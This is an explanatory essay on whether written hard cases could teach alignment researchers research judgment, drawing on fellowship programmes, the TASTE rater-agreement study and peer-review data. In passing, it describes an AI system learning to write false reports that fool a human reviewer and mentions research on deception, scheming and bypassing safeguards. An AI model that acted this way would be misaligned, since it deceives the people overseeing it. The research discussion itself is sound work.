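# Teaching Research Judgment in AI Alignment with Hard Cases

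## What is research judgment, and why is it hard to learn?

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and how to notice when they don't. Much of it concerns systems more capable than today's, which might pursue aims nobody wanted. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a career guide, places most of the work on a spectrum from experiment to theory. At the experimental end, researchers test existing models for faults such as deception or look inside them for the computations behind an answer. At the theoretical end, they prove theorems and reason about how hypothetical systems would behave. Before AI agents took over much of the programming, one researcher in *What is it like doing AI safety work* coded for about six hours on days devoted to experiments, read for an hour and talked with people for one or two. William Saunders, at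 OpenAI, had meetings three days a week, where colleagues discussed, among other things, which experiments to run next.

The programming now takes less human time. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the company's model Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained other models on its own. It found fixes for all ten kinds of alignment failure it tackled. On deception, its best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, according to Anthropic's accompanying technical account. So far, people still decide what to work on. Kanke's *rTaste* (2026) cites a risk assessment by the evaluator METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

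Research judgment, which researchers often call "taste", is the ability to make open-ended research decisions well. Hard cases are written accounts of situations in which competent people might reasonably choose differently. Could a curated set of them teach alignment researchers this judgment faster than experience does?

### The decisions that judgment covers

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model tells users what they want to hear. The researcher must first decide whether the suspicion deserves three months that could go to other work, and then design a test. Counting how often the model agrees with users who are wrong is not enough, because a high count could mean either that the model defers to users or that it cannot answer the questions correctly. Asking each question twice, once plainly and once after the user has stated a wrong opinion, helps to separate these explanations.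 A model that cannot answer the question gets both versions wrong, while one that defers to users answers the plain version correctly and changes its answer when the user states a wrong opinion.

When the results come back, the pattern is reversed in one of twelve subject areas. This could be a clue to the mechanism or it could be chance. If a statistical test raises a false alarm 5% of the time, testing twelve independent areas gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The reversal alone is therefore weak evidence, and the researcher has to decide whether to spend a week investigating it. Later, the effect weakens with each newer model, and the researcher must choose whether to write up the results, change the question or stop.

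No procedure answers these questions, and people disagree about how many of them the word "taste" covers. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the inner workings of neural networks, defines taste narrowly, as roughly the ability to choose good problems. In an interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he widens the definition slightly to include choosing good ways to attack a problem, and he distinguishes taste from technique, the skill of carrying out the work. Jason Wei's essay *Practicing AI research* also defines taste narrowly, as choosing a topic, and groups experiment design with execution as a separate skill.

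Neel Nanda, who works on similar questions at Google DeepMind, defines research taste much more broadly. For Nanda, it covers every ambiguous project decision with no obvious way to find the right answer, including whether to work in an unusual subject area and whether to stop. The definition is broad because Nanda sees good judgment as a fairly general skill, where getting better at one part often helps with the rest.

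A teacher needs to know whether that reason is true, because if judgment is one skill, practice at designing experiments will also improve the choice of problems, but if it is several, a course has to teach each of them. The evidence at hand comes from language models and somewhat favors the view that judgment is several skills. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Kanke had six models propose 415 small experiments, of which AI auditors judged 194 sound, valuable and new. But when the models ranked their own proposals, Kanke found no evidence that their top choices were better than the experiments they had written first. Producing good options and choosing among them seem to be different abilities, at least in these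 systems. The same may not be true of people, so neither result refutes Nanda.

The broad definition is still more useful for teaching because it names decisions, and a teacher can write a decision down, put it to twenty people and compare what they choose. *Research Taste*, an Alignment Forum entry by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, defines taste as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Taste may well feel like that to the researcher, but a teacher cannot inspect an intuition.

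### Slow and noisy feedback

An experiment can give a result in hours or days, but testing whether a research idea is any good often takes months, as Olah points out. A researcher therefore gets feedback on their choice of problems only a few times a year.

Outcomes are also a noisy measure of whether a choice was good. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this problem for AI agents, and the same reasoning applies to people. Let *h* be everything known at the time of the choice, *c* the option chosen and *U* how well things turn out. The better option has the higher expected value E[*U* | *h*, *c*], which averages over all the ways the work might go. A researcher sees only one value of *U*, which depends on execution and circumstances as well as the choice. A coding error, for example, can make a good idea fail. Pan and colleagues address this by comparing several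 attempts at the same task that share a beginning and then diverge. A researcher cannot repeat the same six months with a different choice, and so seldom learns how the rejected option would have done.

Cases let a learner practise on many more decisions than real projects do, but the feedback on each is weaker. A learner who reads about other people's decisions, commits to a choice at each one and then compares it with some verdict might get through fifty in a month. The feedback is weaker because the learner sees only a few pages about somebody else's situation and has never handled the data. Olah recommends the same trade-off more generally, using proxies such as a mentor's ratings to get far more feedback of lower quality.

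Many verdicts from cases can teach a learner as much as a few from real projects, provided the cases are reliable enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner wants to know which of two rules of thumb for choosing problems is better, and picks the one most verdicts favour. If a year of work yields verdicts from three real projects, and each verdict is right 80% of the time, the learner will pick the better rule about 90% of the time. If a month of practice yields verdicts from fifty cases, and each is right only 60% of the time, the learner will pick the better rule about 92% of the time, settling ties by coin toss. A month of cases then matches a year of projects. But if each case verdict is right only 55% of the time, the figure drops to 76%, and the three projects are more reliable.

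This calculation treats the fifty errors as independent. If one expert who underrates theoretical work wrote all fifty verdicts, the errors would tend in the same direction, adding more cases would not cancel them out, and the learner would practice underrating theoretical work too. Real projects offer some protection against this, because an experiment can show that both the researcher and their mentor were wrong. The calculation also assumes that lessons from written cases carry over to live decisions.

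Thinking longer also doesn't seem to make up for missing feedback, at least in models. Pan and colleagues sorted the decisions in their test by when the decisive evidence appeared. Models averaged 62% accuracy when it was already on the record and 21% when it came only after a further check or more substantial work. Guessing would score 25%. Giving two of the models more room to reason barely changed their accuracy. Some decisions that depend on later evidence may be unpredictable at the time, and a learner who draws a firm lesson from how one of those turned out is mistaking luck for good or bad judgment.

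### Questions whose verdict may never arrive

The difficulties described so far would also apply in chemistry, but alignment has another, because many of its questions are about AI systems that do not exist yet. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) observe in *TASTE* that work on misalignment often involves forecasting the risks of future systems, and that research on detecting deception depends on accurately attributing beliefs and intentions to a model, which is itself hard. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. On that view, a researcher can see a method work on today's models and still not know whether developing it was a wise choice.

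Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* separates empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science and gets corrected by experiments, from conceptual research, such as identifying threats or building an overall strategy, which is evaluated mainly by thinking and arguing about it. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, likewise finds no verifiable signal of progress in conceptual research, and counts designing the measurements that experiments rely on as part of it. Cotton-Barratt writes that in current practice this design work is often the hardest part of empirical research. Researchers who run experiments therefore also depend on judgment that the experiments do not check.

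Alignment researchers do get some feedback. Carlsmith classes much of the field's work as empirical, and notes that some questions about deception and oversight began as pure argument and became testable once models improved. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" but points out that researchers can already quantify common failures. But if AI first takes over the work that is easy to verify and gives quick feedback, people will be left with more of the decisions that give them the least chance to learn. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI systems on work of this kind, comparing them with human experts at designing experiments on problems fixed in advance. The tasks were deliberately built to be easy to verify, with quick feedback, and the best model reached the experts' level with less than half the computing time.

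For those decisions, the only feedback available is other people's opinions, which differ. 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that whatever they work on, they will probably find someone in the field who thinks it is useless.

### The terms of teaching and measurement

A case is a written account of a real or realistic situation in which someone had to decide something. For example, a case might describe a family deciding what to do about their twelve-year-old car when they knew that a new clutch would cost £900 and that they had £3,000 in the bank. The case is hard if two sensible mechanics could give different advice. If the chassis has rusted through, the case is easy, even if it involves a lot of arithmetic, because every mechanic would say the same thing.

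The decision point is where the account stops and the reader must commit to a choice. Here, that is when the garage rings to ask whether to go ahead. Pan and colleagues build their test around the same device, which they call a decision fork. They freeze the record of an agent's work where two directions were open, hide everything that came later, and ask for a choice.

The answer key is whatever a teacher compares that choice with. For the car, it might be what happened over the next two years, the majority view of five mechanics, or one good mechanic's explanation of what to weigh and why. Each can mislead. The car may break down after a sensible repair, and the five mechanics may share a prejudice. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a successful outcome. In one set of Kanke's experiments, four groups of agents tested the same hypothesis, and all three AI reviewers read all four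 results as supporting it. Yet only three of the groups had met their own criterion for success, because they had required a difference of 5 percentage points and the fourth had required 8.

A research community's later behaviour can also serve as an answer key, but this rewards learners for predicting what their colleagues will do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) scores AI systems by how well they anticipate the papers that researchers go on to write, and states that a close match does not by itself imply better research.

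When the key is a panel, it matters how often its members agree. Rater agreement is how often two people who judge the same items independently reach the same verdict. Two teachers who mark 100 essays pass or fail and match on 80 have 80% agreement, but if each passed half the essays at random, they would still match on about 50. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance. For the teachers, it is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. Two people who reviewed a sample of Pan and colleagues' decision forks reached 0.973, but they had read how each attempt turned out, which makes agreement easy. The figure also leaves out the forks on which either reviewer had no clear preference. Experienced safety researchers who compare proposals before anyone has carried them out agree much less often.

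Effect size measures how much a course helped. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If learner drivers who used a simulator average 74 on a test, the others average 70 and the standard deviation is 8, the effect size is 0.5. If scores also follow a bell curve, the average simulator-trained driver does better than about 69% of the others. If the standard deviation were 20, the same four-point difference would give an effect size of only 0.2, and the average simulator-trained driver would do better than about 58% of the others.

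## How do alignment researchers learn judgment now?

Alignment researchers learn judgment mainly by apprenticeship. A newcomer joins an experienced researcher's work, makes some of the decisions in a project, and gets the mentor's feedback on those decisions every week or so. PhD students have long learned this way, and fellowships now offer alignment researchers a version that lasts a few months.

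### Who makes the decisions in a fellowship

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a fellowship in Berkeley and London, placed about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in summer 2026. Those figures come from MATS's unsigned analysis of that cohort's admissions, *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* The summer programme was scheduled for 12 weeks and the autumn one for ten, from 28 September to 4 December. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, which gives an autumn fellow at least ten scheduled hours, and they exchange messages between meetings. A research manager also meets most fellows weekly to help with strategy and stalled work. Fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a closing symposium. About three-quarters then continue for another six to twelve months, according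 to MATS (2026), which requires their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work so far.

Mentors differ in how much they let fellows decide. The Anthropic researchers who mentor at MATS pitch projects, and fellows have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. The researcher who pitched the project is then the main decision-maker at its key milestones. Two mentors who study scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, set the overall direction and discuss experiment designs and results with the fellow between meetings. One biosecurity mentor lets fellows pursue almost any project in the area if the mentor agrees it is useful and viable.

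The Anthropic Fellows Program works much like the MATS projects that Anthropic researchers mentor. Fellows spend four months on a project they choose from mentors' pitches and then shape with the mentor. They get about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic planned a first cohort of 10 to 15 people for six months. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, though Anthropic does not break that total down by cohort.

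Many fellows make decisions about experiments week after week but choose a problem only once, often from a list that an experienced researcher has already filtered. There are good reasons for this. Chris Olah suspects that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own research agenda from the start. But as a result, fellows get the least practice at choosing a problem, which is the decision with the slowest feedback.

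### Getting more verdicts from a mentor

The first exercise in Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* addresses this gap. The learner writes a list of research ideas, and a mentor rates each from 1 to 10. The learner thinks about the ratings that seem wrong and then discusses those ideas with the mentor. The exercise trains learners to choose problems, and a learner who lists twenty ideas can get twenty ratings in one meeting.

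Researchers have far more ideas than they can try, and sooner or later somebody else publishes a study based on one of them. In another of Olah's exercises, the learner compares that study's results with what they had expected. The learner doesn't have to run the study or rely on anyone's opinion, but the results may take years to arrive, and they cover only ideas that somebody else also thought worth trying. Olah also recommends interviewing researchers about how they pick problems, and asking where one's own research community has been wrong in the past few years.

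Neel Nanda's version works for almost any decision in a project. Before asking a mentor which of two experiments to run, the learner predicts the answer and the reasons for it. If the mentor disagrees, the learner finds out which consideration they missed, then paraphrases the mentor's argument to check that they understood it. The feedback takes seconds and comes from a conversation that would have happened anyway. Predicting first matters because a mentor's answer can easily seem obvious once heard.

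Nanda suggests treating papers the same way, by predicting the methods, results and limitations before reading on. This trains a sense of which experiments will work and where they are weak, and the learner can check each guess within minutes. But researchers publish successes more readily than failures, so someone who practises only on published papers may come to expect most ideas to work. Authors also make poor choices, so matching what they did doesn't prove good judgment.

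A learner whose ideas are judged by a mentor is partly learning to agree with that mentor. Christian Szegedy, who responded to Olah's exercises, recalled that most of his research errors came from heeding criticism from respected mentors, and that most of his best work began as ideas that everybody dismissed. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias. People who ignored their mentors and were wrong are less likely to be giving research advice.

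### Watching other researchers think

A learner can also study how researchers other than their mentor make decisions. In *Film Study for Research*, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt observes that athletes routinely watch recordings of other players, while most researchers see only one expert, their supervisor, up close. Papers are a poor substitute because they show the finished work but not the thinking behind it.

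As a replacement, Steinhardt mainly recommends blogs in which experts react to new work without much polish. Andrew Gelman, for example, often takes a paper that a reader has sent him and points out what is convincing and what looks doubtful. Steinhardt says he learned more statistics from Gelman's blog than from his classes. He recommends a blog's earlier posts, because writers become more guarded once they have a large audience. Readers can use such posts to practice deciding which results to trust. They also get feedback within minutes, but only if they form an opinion of the paper before reading the expert's.

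Steinhardt reads detailed histories of science to learn about decisions that play out over years, such as which research direction to pursue. *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, for example, covers physicists' dead ends as well as their discoveries, so a reader can see in a week how choices turned out over decades. Steinhardt also mentions the case studies taught in law and business courses, which supply information that would otherwise be hard to gather.

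The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that then focused on alignment theory, ran an exercise called a "fishbowl" at its summer fellows programme. Everyone watched two researchers do research for half an hour. Spectators can see small decisions in that time, such as what to try next or when to drop an approach, but they can't see whether the problem was worth choosing. Nobody tells them whether their own ideas would have been better, and watching experts can also make people overconfident about their own ability.

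Steinhardt pairs film study with a habit he calls act-reflect-ask. After finishing something, the learner considers what could have gone better and replays it mentally until the right decision is clear, or asks someone if it stays unclear. For example, a researcher who sees a proof presented that they could not have come up with would first look for a change in their own thinking that would have led to it, then ask the presenter. The learner can apply the method to any decision they have just made, and may get an answer the same day. It works less well for choosing problems, because the learner must first notice that something went wrong, and a badly chosen problem can look fine for months.

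Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, objected that academic blogs mostly show experts judging and understanding work, which is a different skill from doing the research for a paper. He thought that spending time with an expert and watching what they do in each situation was better training for that. Steinhardt replied that research combines many skills, and that understanding earlier work and developing the taste to judge it are among the more important ones, ahead of programming in most fields. Shimi answered that many people understand prior work well but still cannot produce interesting research, because they also need to have ideas, develop and test them, and adapt to the feedback.

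Shimi is probably right that the two skills are distinct. Kanke's language models are further evidence, since they proposed many good experiments but showed no sign of being able to pick out their best ones. The objection matters less for teaching with cases, because a case is meant to train choosing. Still, if a case lists the options, the learner gets no practice at thinking of them.

Shimi also doubted the comparison with sport, because athletes all want to win the same game, whereas two alignment researchers rarely want to do the same research and so have to adapt whatever they borrow from each other. Steinhardt pointed out that innovative basketball players study film too, and that new ideas often come from people who have mastered the standard skills. Shimi replied that he had trouble finding standard skills that carry over directly, since even running an experiment means different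 things in different research fields. This affects how to build a set of cases, because if Shimi is right, cases about interpreting neural networks may do little for someone who designs safety tests.

Another commenter suggested going through the Alignment Forum, where some researchers post unfinished work, and curating the sequences of posts that led to significant insights. The result would be close to a set of cases, except that the reader would never have to decide anything.

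### Practising without an expert

Richard Ngo's *Alignment research exercises* is a list of a few dozen problems rated from one to three stars for difficulty. Some cover standard machine learning and others are open research questions. In one two-star exercise, the reader designs an experiment to test whether a network trained to stop showing some pattern of thought has kept it in a form that is harder to detect. In others, the reader looks for the flaw in a well-known proposal or assesses a paper's argument. The exercises train experiment design and the criticism of ideas. Ngo also tells readers to keep asking whether each exercise is useful at all, which gives them some practice in choosing problems.

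The main weakness of Ngo's exercises is the lack of feedback. Ngo had not solved all of them, warned that the star ratings might be significantly off, and asked readers to contribute answers. One reader who followed a link to a supplied answer had great difficulty seeing how it was relevant, and wrote a different one. An exercise on evolution does give feedback within a few minutes. The reader predicts how insects would evolve if experimenters kept favouring the smaller groups, then follows a link to some answers and considers whether a particular bias affected the prediction. For most of the list, learners get feedback only if they find someone willing to read their answer.

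Researchers can criticize their own ideas using a method that alignment theorist Paul Christiano describes in *My research methodology*, which Raemon and colleagues list under research taste. Christiano alternates between proposing an algorithm and looking for a story in which it fails. For example, the proposal might be to reward an AI system whenever a human reviewer approves its report. In one failure story, the system learns to write reports that look right to the reviewer even when they are false. The researcher might then add a second system that points out errors, and look for a story in which that fails too, perhaps because neither system can recognize the error.

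Inventing stories about how a proposal could fail trains researchers to choose between theoretical approaches and to decide when to abandon one. A round can take minutes, and the exercise also works for AI systems that do not exist yet, which researchers cannot experiment on. But the same person has to invent the failure and decide whether it is plausible. A researcher with poor judgment may discard a good proposal because of a far-fetched story or keep a bad one because no story came to mind.

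In group courses, other learners provide the feedback. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses in AI safety, has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, according to its *Technical AI Safety*. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024), which it has since replaced, gives examples of group activities. In one, participants spent five minutes voting on claims such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs". Pairs then had ten minutes to find where their votes differed and which beliefs explained the difference, followed by a fifteen-minute group discussion. This trains participants' views about which risks matter, and so indirectly how they choose problems. In another activity, each participant taught a partner about a real AI system that had misbehaved. The partner then had to explain from memory what the system should have done, what it did instead and what kind of failure that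 was. This trains diagnosis, and participants find out within minutes whether the explanation was understood.

BlueDot's closest approach to a hard case was a role-play. Participants were told that a company would release a powerful AI system in 24 hours, and they had to agree on a plan. The facilitator then gave them news to respond to. The role-play had a decision point, but the news was the same whatever the group had decided. It was based on the assumption that they had alerted world leaders, so a group with a different plan learned nothing about how that plan would have worked out. In all three activities, participants got quick feedback, but it came from other beginners.

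### What the programmes have measured

None of these programmes appears to have published a measured gain in research judgment. They have published figures on careers, satisfaction and self-rated skills.

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. More than 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company full-time. But *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Laura Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programmes including MATS, Anthropic's fellowship, ARENA and BlueDot, found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results.

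Without a comparison, it is hard to know how much of the success comes from choosing good applicants. In a MATS alumni survey that Thomas-Walters discusses, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people this motivated might well have entered the field anyway. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied that its main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible. That goal is reasonable, but people can start a job sooner without getting better at choosing problems.

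ARENA, which teaches machine-learning skills for safety research in London, has published more detail than most programs. Its course in May and June 2026 had 26 participants, who rated their enjoyment at 8.8 out of 10. Six had full-time jobs in the field lined up by the end, but ARENA notes that all six offers came before the course began. Participants' average rating of their own skill rose over the course from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, and from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluating language models. These ratings mostly concern techniques. They also depend on how accurately participants judged their starting level, which a significant minority later said they had underestimated.

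MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows directly about their research taste. On average, they judged that it had improved by 1.35 points out of 10, less than their breadth of knowledge (1.93) or depth of technical skill (1.53). This is some evidence that fellows feel their judgment improving, but someone with poor taste is poorly placed to rate it. MATS also found that 38% of the fellows considered mentorship the most valuable part of the programme. A later MATS survey, to which 123 alumni chose to respond in 2025, combined research and technical skill in one answer. That answer was the most common explanation of how the programme had helped, with 32 mentions, just ahead of a stronger CV with 30.

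MATS tests judgment when selecting fellows. For the summer 2026 cohort, 393 applicants took a research-taste test in which they evaluated a fictional research direction. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes the test for the autumn cohort, in which the applicant had about an hour and a half to come up with hypotheses and decide which follow-ups to prioritize. The applicant never learned the score, so the test was practice without feedback.

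The test predicts mentors' choices modestly. In random pairs of one applicant whom a mentor ranked and one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher taste score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Mentors seem to have seen the results, so part of this may reflect their use of the test. The scores were almost unrelated to those from the rest of the application, with a correlation of 0.03. The test still seems to measure something fairly consistent rather than mostly noise, because the correlation between its two halves was 0.64 in MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*. It remains unknown whether the test measures good research judgment, because the scores were compared with mentors' preferences and not with applicants' later research.

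AI assistance also complicates the test. MATS flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools, and their average score of 64.2 almost equalled the top tier's. A course that gave such a test at the start and end would have to supervise it, or the scores might reflect the learners' AI tools rather than their own judgment.

Mentors' ratings of fellows do not isolate judgment either. Mentors score several aspects of a fellow's performance, but a single factor accounts for 60–70% of the variation, according to an overview of the selection data (MATS, 2026). The overview attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who is impressed by a fellow overall rates every aspect higher. A similar pattern would be expected if, as Nanda believes, good judgment is a fairly general skill, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research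 leads and funders in late 2025, MATS recommended that programmes standardize their mentor evaluations.

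## Do experienced alignment researchers judge research well?

A mentor's ratings or a case's answer key can teach newcomers to choose good projects only if the person who wrote them can tell which projects are good. Checking this directly would mean comparing researchers' verdicts with how the projects turned out, which takes years. Measuring how often researchers agree is much easier. Frequent disagreement limits how good their judgment can be, because when two people give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right, since they can share a mistake.

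### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test whether AI models can judge safety research. To compare the models with human verdicts, they recruited ten researchers through MATS and Constellation, an independent AI safety research centre. The ten had between six months and four years of experience, so the results may not apply to the field's most senior people.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The team gave it 93 projects that full-time researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellows, and it inferred questions that might have prompted those projects. It then wrote new proposals to answer such questions. After several rounds of selection, the team had 135 proposals of about 250 words each, three for each of 45 questions.

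Four researchers judged each set of three proposals. They imagined themselves as mentors choosing a four-month project for two fellows, and scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of a full-time alignment researcher). They also rated their confidence in each set as weak, medium or strong. They first worked alone, with 90 minutes for five sets. They then split into two pairs, discussed the same five sets for an hour, and revised their scores. Including discussion, they had ten minutes per proposal, which one reader thought was too little to form a considered opinion.

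Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher with the two in the other pair, who had taken no part in the discussion. They checked how often the others also scored proposal A above proposal B when one researcher did, leaving out ties. Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each researcher picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Setting this to 0.53 gives a *p* of about 0.62. Judges that accurate would still be useful if they gave enough verdicts, as in the earlier comparison of cases with real projects. But shared mistakes also raise agreement, so the researchers may have been right less often than that. They may even have been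 guessing, since guessing would produce about 50% agreement, which is close to 53%.

Discussion alone did not improve overall agreement with the other pair, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. It ended at 42% for judgments with medium confidence and 46% for those with weak confidence. Discussion seems to have helped the confident researchers more than pooling opinions would have, because averaging their original scores with their partner's gave only 57% agreement.

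The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, and 30 of them involve one researcher's judgments, whose agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. Six other researchers improved more, but each contributed at most eight comparisons, and the remaining three contributed none.

Counting only confident judgments also changes which proposals are included. If the researchers in the other pair were still right 62% of the time, even someone who always picked the better proposal would agree with them only 62% of the time. Agreement of 68% therefore suggests that the confident judgments were about clearer pairs of proposals, on which everyone did better, or that the researchers made some of the same mistakes. With so few comparisons, it could also be luck.

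For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion, and they limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate 77% agreement on the remaining 92 pairs, though the estimate varies from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the limit removes. It also mixes scores from different people, because often no single researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where one researcher had scored both, they report 83% agreement. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 verdicts. On 16 pairs, most of the comparisons with other researchers went against the official answer.

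Researchers can therefore produce an answer key that their colleagues mostly accept, but they do it by dropping the pairs they were unsure about or saw little difference between. That tends to remove the hard cases, which would be the most useful ones for a course in judgment.

### Which disagreements could teaching remove?

The team recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, summarize them. The model then sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. The percentages are rough because many disagreements have more than one cause, and because a model both created and applied the categories.

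In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 6%, both found the text confusing, and in 5% they differed over how well the proposal answered the question. None of these disagreements concern research judgment, and better editing and clearer instructions would remove many of them. In a further 9%, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. A teacher can supply the missing paper, but in real research, knowing what others have done is part of choosing well.

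The largest group of disagreements, at 23%, came from different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize or how future AI systems would behave. Teaching could reduce some of these disagreements and also make people more accurate. If ten past projects tried a technique on new models and it failed in eight, a learner who has studied them can better predict whether it will work in the next one. Teachers have no such record for systems that don't exist yet, so a course could bring learners' expectations about those systems closer together only by passing on the teacher's own expectations.

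Another 21% came from giving different weight to importance, tractability (how feasible the work is) and novelty. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal to check whether methods for bypassing a model's safeguards leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. They understood each other's reasons and still disagreed. Teaching learners to favour simple first steps would make them agree more often, but it would not show that such steps lead to better research. A case can, however, make learners say which consideration decided their choice.

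The remaining 19% fit none of these categories. If we take these figures at face value, resolving well over a third of the disagreement would probably require better materials or background knowledge, and resolving about a quarter would require evidence about what has worked. Teaching should perhaps explain the disagreements over priorities without trying to resolve them.

### Can AI models supply the verdicts?

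If models could predict experts' preferences, a learner could get a verdict on any idea within seconds. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs, and the best, Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Grok 4.5 scored 58%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 is barely distinguishable from guessing and the order of the top models means little. The comparison includes no models released after late July 2026.

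The models' scores varied somewhat with the prompt and the amount of reasoning. Kimi K3 scored 66% when the team showed it examples of the researchers' earlier ratings. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62% when the team asked for its own opinion instead of asking it to predict a particular researcher's. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% at full effort.

When two proposals were written for the same question, Fable 5 tended to favour whichever answered it more directly, although the instructions said not to. With the questions shown, it scored 31% on the 18 pairs of this kind and 69% on pairs written for different questions. This weakness is specific enough to correct, and hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points.

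The researchers' 77% is well above the best model's 60%, but the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not, so the gap doesn't show that experts judge proposals better than models do. When a reader pointed this out, one of the researchers behind TASTE accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The best model's 60% also can't be fairly compared with the researchers' 53% before discussion, because the 53% includes all the unclear proposal pairs that the filters removed.

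All these scores measure how well a model matches researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. When five models rated the proposals for importance, tractability and novelty, the researchers' choices correlated with the novelty ratings at 0.36 to 0.51, but with importance at only 0.07 to 0.23. The researchers may have favored novelty because it is easier to recognize than importance in a few minutes of reading, or the models may rate importance badly.

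A side experiment came closest to checking whether reviewers' judgments were correct. Baig and colleagues had reviewers compare model-written proposals with paraphrased versions of proposals by human researchers. If full-time researchers have better ideas than the model, good judges should usually prefer theirs. The reviewers preferred the human proposals about half the time, and agreed with each other only about half the time. They had not discussed the proposals, and the team had forced both kinds into a similar style, which may have helped the model. The team concluded that the reviewers needed more time and a discussion.

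The team's own judgment was no better when tested in a real competition. In December 2025, they picked the two proposals they considered best from 40 written by a model and entered them in the first round of selection for Anthropic's fellowship. The reviewers, who did not know that a model had written the proposals, ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

### Reviewers of papers and grants also disagree

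Reviewers in the wider field of machine learning also show low agreement. In 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, secretly sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). Their 77% agreement matches the figure for the filtered TASTE pairs, but the two are not equivalent, because the committees rejected most papers and so would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance.

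Cohen's kappa allows a fairer comparison because it corrects for chance agreement. For the conference, it is (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649), or about 0.34. With chance agreement at 50%, the TASTE researchers' kappa was 0.06 before discussion and 0.36 for confident judgments after it. For the filtered pairs, it was 0.54. The confident TASTE judgments were therefore about as consistent as a conference committee's, even though the committees read whole papers with results and the researchers read 250-word descriptions of work that nobody had done.

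With a kappa of 0.34, acceptance still depends a lot on luck. Each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. The committees agreed even less about the best work. One picked 29 papers to highlight and the other 25, with three in common. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe an earlier version of the experiment from 2014 and attribute about half the variation in recommendations to subjective opinion.

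In some of the disagreements at NeurIPS, one committee was right because it had found an incorrect proof, or nearly identical earlier work, that the other had missed. A third committee that also missed the problem would have increased agreement without improving the decision. But when the organizers asked senior reviewers about papers the committees had split on, 48% of responses called the paper borderline, and only 7% said the other committee had been right. Even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

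Grant reviewers have a task closer to TASTE's, because they judge work before anyone does it. For *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced reviewers for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and divided them into four panels that drew on the same 25 applications. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels.

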